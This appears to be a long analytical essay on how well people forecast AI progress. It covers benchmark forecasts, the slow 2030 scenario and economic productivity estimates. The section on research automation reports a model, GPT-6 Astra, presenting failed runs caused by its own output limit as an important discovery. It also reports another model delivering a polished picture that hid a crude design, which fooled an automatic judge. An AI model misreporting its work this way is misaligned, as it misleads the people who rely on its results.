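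### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, also predicted FrontierMath scores, but for the end of 2030. In the panel's first report, Karger and colleagues give a median forecast of 75% for the experts and 50% for the public. Of the experts, 23% expected a score of 90% or more. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date, so at least three quarters of the experts had set their central forecast too low.

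However, the 94% and the 40.7% from the end of 2025 come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full set. Some of the rise may come from these corrections, because answers once marked wrong due to a faulty answer key might now be marked right. The corrections would have to account for 19 of the 94 points to bring the score down to the median expert's forecast for 2030.

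Earlier evidence had pointed to a lower limit. In 2025 Epoch AI combined over 120 test runs by different models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It estimated in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that even many more attempts probably wouldn't get them past 70%. The estimate applied only to the models of 2025, and about a year later it would have been wrong as a limit on AI in general.

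A forecast's score can depend heavily on the deadline. Metaculus asked *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was no. Anyone who gave this a high probability scored badly, although AI passed 85% within nine months of the deadline, at least on the corrected test.

LEAP's experts were even further off on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

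The test behind this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was very small. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. If GPT-5.2 could solve only 14% of such problems, it would have had about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The forecasting question also counts the best score by any model, even if later sets of problems prove harder, so one lucky result is enough to settle it. The experts very probably underestimated AI, but five correct answers are too few to show by how much.

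Todd instead says that AI reached 53% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025. The two figures may be for different models or sets of problems. On a set of 15 problems, 53% is eight correct answers, and the two figures differ by only three problems.

Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted scores of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro and 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Both forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low. He did better on METR's time horizons. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October.

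Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored them himself. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the range he had given and two were far too slow. Five forecasts are too few to show how good a forecaster he is.

People can agree more easily on whether a benchmark forecast missed than on whether a forecast about real work did. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster scored her own predictions for 2026 five months early. She writes that her January forecast of the 50% time horizon for software already looked too low by early March. She also thought at first that AI had disproved her prediction that no AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look she found this ambiguous.

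### Why a straight line can mislead

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had reached in 2024, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while nearly all the problems are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest problems are left. Forecasters can straighten out such a curve by converting each score into log-odds. For a score *p*, written as a number between 0 and 1, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For FrontierMath this gives:

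- 2% becomes ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.9.
- 40% becomes ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.4.
- 94% becomes ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.8.

The rise from 40% to 94% is much larger than the rise from 2% to 40% in percentage points (54 compared with 38), but slightly smaller in log-odds (about 3.2 compared with about 3.5).

Suppose someone at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the score in September 2026. The score had risen by 38 points in a year, so a straight line would add about 28 points in nine months, giving 68%. The same line would reach an impossible 116% by the end of 2027. In log-odds, the score had risen by 3.5 units in a year, so nine months would add about 2.6. That would take the log-odds from −0.4 to 2.2, which is a score of 90%, much closer to the 94% that AI reached.

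This example makes the method look better than it is. If the forecaster had started from o3's 24% instead of 2%, the rise during 2025 would have been less than 0.8 units, and the forecast for September would have been only about 54%. On MATH, the best score rose by 2.6 units in the year to June 2022 and by 0.8 in the following year. Using log-odds keeps forecasters from mistaking a small rise near the bottom of the scale for slow progress, but it doesn't let them predict when a model like Minerva will arrive.

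### The State of AI Report's yearly predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partly right ones count as half.

We can't compare the 48% success rate with the tournament results, because the predictions had no probabilities. That rate would be poor for events that most people expected, but very good for events with a 10% chance. The report's writers say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events, such as a particular merger falling through. They also grade the predictions themselves, and in the latest round five of the ten verdicts were "partial", the category most open to generous grading.

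They scored highest on the AI industry, including products and adoption, with 75% for the 2018 to 2024 editions, counting partial successes as half. They scored 63% on research and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one more hit in either category would have raised its score to as much as 63%.

Many of the missed predictions were mainly wrong about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. This counted as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Some predictions were wrong altogether, such as the one that investment in humanoid robots would decline.

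### Who forecast AI best?

On benchmarks, the best forecasts mostly came from people who followed AI closely. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well in 2023, AI experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and AI Digest's readers came close on most of the benchmarks for 2025. But these groups answered different questions at different times, so it would be wrong to rank them. When AI is improving fast, one year of progress is also easier to predict than three or five, although Prieto found no such difference in the Metaculus tournament.

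Superforecasters are good at forecasting in general. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues tested how well people could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters did this 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

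That skill carried over to AI only in part. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched the specialists across all subjects, but gave much lower probabilities to the AI progress that followed. The reason may have been a lack of information rather than poor judgment. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had just scored 50%, and Steinhardt thinks they had not anticipated this, while some of the AI experts may have heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

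The difference has been smaller on the LEAP panel, where superforecasters and experts mostly agree and both underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend scoring AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately on questions that settle within two years, so people know whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

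Such scores will need many different kinds of questions, because several questions about AI can provide little more evidence than one. If the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the probabilities in the table would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If the four outcomes always occurred together, they would count as only one question, and the evidence would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

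Related questions provide less evidence about forecasting accuracy than the same number of independent ones. If there are *n* questions and the correlation between the errors on any two of them is *r*, the average error is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even a thousand with that correlation are less informative than two independent ones. We don't know the true correlation for AI forecasts, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks for 2025 tend to rise together, perhaps because they all partly measure the same general ability.

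The tournaments also share benchmarks. MATH and MMLU were in both Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, so Minerva and GPT-4 proved the forecasts wrong in both. FrontierMath was in AI Digest's survey, LEAP and Todd's review. The many underestimates may therefore reflect only two or three large surprises, most of them in mathematics.

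## How much of the slow scenario for 2030 has AI already exceeded?

Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for the end of 2030 includes about ten AI abilities and limits, from writing literature reviews to loading a dishwasher. By late 2026, AI had already exceeded the scenario in mathematics and had probably matched it in software, but robots still fell short of it in housework.

These verdicts and those below are our own reading of the evidence. Karger and colleagues asked only which scenario would match best overall, not whether each item would come true.

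We use the survey's own standard, which requires an AI system to be about as reliable as a professional and its computing to cost no more than the professional's salary for the same length of time.

Taken literally, that cost rule would penalise AI for being fast. Suppose a job takes a programmer eight hours at $50 an hour, and an AI system does it in ten minutes for $60 of computing. The programmer earns about $8 in ten minutes, so the system would fail the test even though it saves the client $340. We therefore compare the cost of the whole job.

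Some items are limits, such as no car being able to drive itself everywhere. We count a limit as met if it still holds, and as exceeded if AI has broken it.

### Freelance programming

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The Remote Labor Index benchmark tests AI on real freelance work, though not only programming. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

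When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. If we treat the projects as a random sample of freelance work, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 21%, still far below half.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, which is less than the median freelancer's price. They chose that limit so that most projects could finish within it.

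However, the 15.8% is a poor measure of AI's programming ability, because the projects also include architecture, animation, audio and jewellery design. The Center for AI Safety lists coding among the work that AI can finish in minutes but would take a person hours.

METR's software tasks suggest a much higher success rate. If recent models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours and a constant error rate, they would succeed on about 87% of eight-hour tasks (0.5 to the power of 8/40).

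But code can pass automated tests and still not be good enough to use. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study of models' bug fixes on SWE-bench Verified. The study reportedly found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests. At that rate, a score of 87% would fall to about 44%.

The same comment also estimates this another way. When maintainers instead of automatic tests judged the work, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about eight. If a 40-hour horizon shrank in the same proportion, it would be 6.4 hours, and the success rate on eight-hour jobs would be about 42%.

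Both estimates are close to half, so we count this item as probably met. But the estimates are very rough, because they rely on a second-hand account and apply a finding about an older model doing short bug fixes to newer models doing day-long jobs. Newer models may write cleaner code, which would make the estimates too low. Newer models may also fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, as GPT-5 did, which would make the estimates too high.

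Real freelance jobs also involve work that these tests leave out. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could replace a whole profession. Scale Labs excluded projects that required talking to the client. A freelancer who builds a website for a restaurant may spend the first hour finding out that the owner mainly wants customers to be able to book a table.

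### Why it matters who marks the work

Developers often use AI to grade AI's work, because human judges are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, adjusting an automatic judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. It then used the judge on two newer models. The automatic judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

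One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. To notice the model's flaws, a judge has to open it in design software and look around, which AI systems still do badly.

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such judges can help show which of two models is better. They are much less useful for deciding whether AI has reached a professional standard.

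### Research and new ideas

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. AI has already exceeded this in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence reports that within a couple of months in 2026, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers verified the results. These questions are less famous than the Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI claims to have solved, but the answers are better confirmed.

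Several people doubted that the agents could explain this work well enough for a publishable paper. The scenario is only about finding solutions, not replacing mathematicians, so this doubt doesn't affect whether AI has exceeded it.

AI has done less well at planning and running experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

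In one task, Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on the length of their output, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might well have believed it.

The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The 65% therefore leaves out some work that AI could already do.

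In the same part of the scenario, AI can write literature reviews on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student. The mathematical proofs and Epoch AI's results don't settle whether AI can do this, so we give no verdict. A good test would have specialists compare reviews without knowing who wrote them, and check for missing or invented papers. It would also have to cover obscure subjects, where a model may have little to learn from.

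### An hour's work for an assistant

At home, AI in the slow scenario is as good as a competent human assistant at any well-defined task that takes a person an hour or less. It can draft e-mails, gather news articles and top up an online grocery order. It can also plan and book a week-long family holiday that seems like a good travel agent's work.

In software, AI is probably close to this standard. In May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours. Assuming a constant error rate, that model would succeed on about 93% of one-hour software tasks, and later models have longer horizons. An assistant who got one simple task in 14 wrong would be annoying but might keep the job, depending on the work.

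A household assistant mostly does things other than write software, though. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software, and ordering groceries or booking a hotel can involve a lot of clicking through websites. A mistake may also be hard to undo. If an assistant books flights for the wrong week, the family may lose the money.

The Remote Labor Index is another reason not to assume that AI can do a task just because it is short. Models' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and testing a fast-moving video game as work that a skilled person can do quickly but AI still can't. We therefore count the assistant item as only partly met. AI can handle much of the writing, but its reliability on errands is unproven.

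### Complaints, songs and novels

We give no verdict on customer service, songs or novels, because the studies discussed here don't test them. All three are measurable.

In the slow scenario, a company that adds AI to its customer service team can expect it to resolve most complaints. To test this, it would be better to ask customers a week later whether their problem had gone away than to measure the share of conversations that end without a human agent, since that share includes customers who gave up. The test would also have to use a normal mix of complaints, because a system that handles only forgotten passwords could resolve nearly all of them and still be unable to help someone whose sofa arrived with a leg missing.

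The scenario includes a test for music, in which listeners would have to judge a three-minute AI song as good as one from a major record label, without knowing which was which. In a similar test with pictures from October 2024, which Karger and colleagues used as a quiz question, 11,000 people tried to tell AI images from human art. The median participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

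That is weak evidence about songs, both because pictures are different and because the organisers chose high-quality images with no obvious signs of their origin. A system that makes one excellent song and 49 dull ones could do well in a similar test if someone picked out the excellent one, but it wouldn't be as reliable as a professional songwriter. People might also prefer the human song even if they can't tell which one is AI's.

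In the slow scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting to remove plot holes and changes of style. A good short story is poor evidence that AI can write a good novel, because these problems get worse with length. For example, a character who loses a hand in chapter 2 must still be missing it in chapter 30. Editors could test whether AI novels need heavy rewriting by editing novels without knowing who wrote them and recording how much they changed.

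The Remote Labor Index includes some creative work, though nothing as long as a novel. One client wanted a cartoon advertisement, about a minute long, for a tree-care company. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models made smoother animations that fitted the voiceover better, but even Fable 5's version wasn't good enough to accept as finished work.

### Driverless cars

The slow scenario includes better driverless cars, but none that reach level 5, the highest grade of automation. A level-5 car could drive on any road in its part of the world, at any time of day and in any weather in which a typical driver could reasonably drive.

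UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in 2026, and that the company now operates in 15 markets. In October 2026, Waymo set out to add nearly 250 square miles to its service area in five cities within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

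But the cars still only work within set areas. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. The company had started a service in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow.

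The ban is relevant to a scenario about what cars can do, rather than where they may legally drive, because the regulator was responding to how the cars had behaved. Even without the ban, the limits on snow and service areas would rule out level 5.

Waymo's trouble with floods is less clear-cut, because the definition of level 5 makes an exception for flooded roads that a human driver couldn't manage either. Waymo stopped its San Francisco service twice in November because of heavy rain, but the cars' behaviour in the water is stronger evidence against them. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crossing, and other cars had to drive around it. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car later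 drove into a flooded road in Atlanta.

Waymo's cars can do far more than in 2020, but they can't go everywhere a person can drive, so the scenario's description of driverless cars still fits.

### Robots in homes and factories

In the slow scenario, robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load and unload the dishwasher. They are slower than most people, need things to stay in the same place, and sometimes need human help. This is a much lower bar than in another survey question, which is about a household robot that succeeds more than 99% of the time at four out of five chores.

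The best measurement comes from Figure, an American robot maker. In September 2026 it reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. An otherwise similar system without Figure's data on how people behave completed 9%.

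These trials were harder than the scenario requires in one respect, because the homes were unfamiliar. Robots would probably do better in a single home where nobody moved the furniture. But they failed 44% of the time in the trials, and at that rate they would need much more than occasional help. The trials also didn't include making coffee or using a dishwasher, and the figures come from the company itself.

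Robots already on sale don't change this assessment much. The American company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for about $20,000. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press test, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold each piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, so the test showed what the robot's body could do rather than what its AI could do.

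1X's NEO robot is supposed to do basic chores by itself, and owners can book a remote operator for anything harder. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Bornich concedes that some remote control will be necessary if customers want everything to work perfectly from the first day.

Other companies make bolder claims. UniX AI, a Chinese firm, says its robot can clean toilets and fry an egg, and an American start-up, Tau Robotics, hires out cleaning robots for $30 an hour in a trial open to 1,000 homes. But Maule warns in *Have your say* that companies usually film their demonstrations in tidy, controlled settings, and that a hidden operator still steers some supposedly autonomous robots through the difficult parts. We consider the household item not met until someone outside these companies counts how often the robots succeed without help.

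In the slow scenario, machines in advanced factories do precise, repetitive work that needs little adaptability. Some machines already did such work before the survey. During a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in 2025, a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's mobile network, but the scenario doesn't rule out such preparations.

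### The verdicts

| Item in the slow scenario | Best evidence | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | None considered here | No verdict |
| New solutions to difficult problems are rare | Planned Obsolescence: formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions in mathematics | Exceeded in mathematics only |
| Half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs | METR's software tasks, adjusted for rejected work: about 42–44% | Probably met |
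| Most customer complaints resolved | None considered here | No verdict |
| A three-minute song as good as a major label's | None considered here | No verdict |
| Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | None considered here | No verdict |
| Well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour | Forecasting Research Institute: 80% success on three-hour software tasks | Partly met |
| No car that drives itself everywhere | Los Angeles Times: no freeways, and snow still in testing | Met |
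| Slow household robots that need a consistent setting | Figure's own trials: 56% of other chores | Not met |
| Repetitive factory work | BMW's trial: over 90,000 parts | Met |

AI is furthest ahead of the scenario in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Software comes next, because automatic tests catch many mistakes but not everything that makes code unpleasant to work with. AI does worse on designs and animations, which someone has to look at and judge. It is furthest behind in housework, because each practice attempt takes time and may break something, so robots can't practise nearly as much as a programming model can.

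AI has not yet reached the moderate scenario, even in software. That scenario requires AI to complete almost all five-day freelance programming jobs. Recent models succeed on only about half of METR's week-long tasks, and that figure doesn't account for whether the code is fit to use.

People who thought in 2025 that AI had already achieved the slow scenario were too generous, since the household robots it includes were still missing a year later. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* noted in December 2025 that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect robots that could do various household chores until mid-2032, after the scenario's 2030 deadline.

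The panel in 2030 may therefore have to choose a single scenario even if AI can prove new theorems but can't reliably load a dishwasher. Two experts who agree on the facts could vote differently because one gives more weight to research and the other to robotics.

Some of the verdicts could also change quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, a gain of about 2.0 in log-odds, and another gain of that size would raise it to about 58%. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, but if progress continued at roughly that rate, AI would be able to do most of these freelance projects well before 2030.

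## Could AI's uses stay narrow even if its abilities grow?

Even if AI can do most freelance projects by 2030, clients may not give it the work. They would have to trust it, find that it saved them money, and change whatever else depended on the project. Some economists and computer scientists expect this to take so long that AI will have only a modest effect on the economy in 2030, however capable it is by then.

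### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind is Daron Acemoglu's, which Erdil criticises. It covers total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If a bakery sells more bread than last year with the same bakers and ovens, its total factor productivity has gone up.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a rule called Hulten's theorem. Under this rule, the productivity gain from making a task cheaper is the task's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage saved. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of a country's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so its productivity rises by about 0.5%.

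Acemoglu takes his inputs from earlier studies:

- The share of work that AI could affect, 19.9%, comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models, and software built on them, could help with.
- The share of that work worth automating within ten years, 23%, comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images.
- Where firms do use AI, they will save 27% of the labour cost. This is the average from two studies, in which AI made customer service staff 14% more productive and cut the time for writing tasks by 40%.
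- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the total cost is about 14.4%.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, so AI changes about 5% of all work. Multiplying that by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, so productivity is 0.66% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. In a $30 trillion economy, that gain would eventually be worth about $200 billion a year. The April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a figure of 0.71%.

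The 23% is probably the weakest of these numbers. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it from what vision systems cost at the time, and those are expensive to set up. A bakery that wants a camera to spot spoiled ingredients has to pay someone to build and train the system, but it can have a chatbot answer its suppliers' emails for a monthly subscription. The share of language work worth automating could easily be higher than 23%, and it should rise as AI gets cheaper.

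The 27% saving is also uncertain. It could be too low, because both studies behind it used models that are now several generations old. But those studies also covered work that suits AI unusually well, and Acemoglu thinks this makes even his own estimate too high.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu calls a task easy for AI to learn if there is a reliable measure of success and a fairly simple link between action and outcome. His examples include boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone who is locked out of a computer. A task is hard to learn if the right action depends on many details of the situation and nobody can say objectively whether it worked. Finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment is a hard task. The patient may recover without the treatment or stay ill despite it, so the outcome doesn't show clearly whether the doctor was right.

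Acemoglu expects AI to do hard tasks only about as well as the average person doing them, because it has to learn them mostly by imitating people. He therefore expects smaller savings on hard tasks than on easy ones, which lowers his estimate from 0.66% to less than 0.53%. Assuming that a quarter of the affected tasks are hard and that AI saves a quarter as much on them gives roughly the same result: 0.66% × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) ≈ 0.54%.

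This fits Karpathy's view of checkable tasks, but Acemoglu's correction lowers the total by only about a fifth. His forecast is low mainly because he expects AI to change only 5% of work. His expectation that it will do badly at hard tasks matters much less.

### How much the inputs matter

The estimate is the product of several inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. If AI could affect 39.8% of work instead of 19.9%, the gain would be about 1.3% over ten years, or 0.13 percentage points a year. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving together would multiply the result by eight, to about 5.3%.

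Other economists have used the same kind of calculation and reached much higher numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, draw on a wider range of studies for each input and get 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. They make another estimate by assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technological revolutions did. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), allow for wider use and more capable AI.

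| Estimate | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with the exposed share doubled | 0.13 |
| OECD | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task by task | 0.07 to 1.24 (median 0.68) |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | 0.8 to 1.3 |

Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68 points of growth a year adds up to about 7% over ten years, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Multiplying each of Acemoglu's three inputs by about 2.2 gives the same result. AI would then affect 44% of work, automating half of that work would be profitable, and firms would save 32% of the total cost. Neither these inputs nor Acemoglu's are absurd.

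The exposed share also differs between countries. The Indian Express' *The AI challenge* cites a 2026 World Bank report that found 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in the rest of the world. These are shares of jobs rather than tasks, so they can't be used directly in Acemoglu's formula, but they suggest that the formula would give a lower result for the whole world than for America.

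None of these estimates shows how difficult AI's work will be. The 5% of work that AI changes in Acemoglu's calculation could be all routine e-mails or all structural engineering, and with the same costs and savings, the productivity gain would be the same. The calculation also covers only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products, as well as any effect AI might have by speeding up science, which Acemoglu doesn't expect to matter much within ten years.

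It may be impossible to tell in 2030 who was right, because productivity growth varies from year to year for many other reasons. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point and each year is independent. The five-year average would then have a standard error of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 points. An effect of 0.07 points would be too small to detect, and even an effect of 0.68 points would be only about one and a half times the standard error.

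### Why invention, products and adoption run at different speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, also expect slow economic effects, but they argue mainly from the history of technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

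Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption. An example in Narayanan's slides, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also divides adoption into early use and full adaptation. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. People would have fully adapted once they expected software made for each user's own needs.

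Products can lag far behind methods when mistakes have serious consequences. In a few hours of playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person. Developers of driverless cars have used a similar cycle, in which better software allows more driving, and more driving produces the data for better software. Their work has taken over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of half-trained cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many office tasks fall between these two cases. Booking the wrong flight won't kill anyone, but a travel firm still can't let an AI agent make a million such mistakes in order to learn.

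A demonstration can also seem closer to a finished product than it is. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues (2026) pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the records of the run. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents may have drawn on examples from their training. The critics still accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

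Once a product exists, the people who might use it have to change how they work. That is why American factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on the historian Paul David, explain that the motors alone hardly helped. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom, and hired and trained them differently.

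Adoption is slowest where mistakes can seriously harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of neural network behind modern language models. A more complex model can fail in ways that nobody notices beforehand. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

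In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to their readers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when people disappointed by GPT-5 took their side, since how good a new model is isn't evidence for or against their view.

They predict something like the assisting role for AI, but not that it will be confined to short, routine or easily checked work. They expect people's jobs to consist more and more of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking their work, because badly supervised AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. When researchers who expect much faster change asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025.

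### What the critics answer

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is the best-known opponent of this view. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, each version helping to build a better one, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Such a system might, for example, work out how to reorganise a factory in a week instead of waiting for managers to learn by trial and error.

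Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are outside the AI. A system that redesigns itself still can't make a drug trial finish sooner, change the law, or persuade a hospital's staff to trust it. They give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. Better technology exists and the harm from the delay is obvious, but the institutions haven't managed to adopt it.

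This is a good reply about hospitals and airports, but it is weaker for work that involves few outsiders, like writing software at an AI company, where the people who build a new model can start using it the same day. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are slow to change. That still takes years in most industries, but not necessarily decades.

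The two Princeton researchers do acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. The exception had become more prominent by July 2026, when Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a large machine learning conference in Seoul that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improving AI. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the exception could become relevant before 2030.

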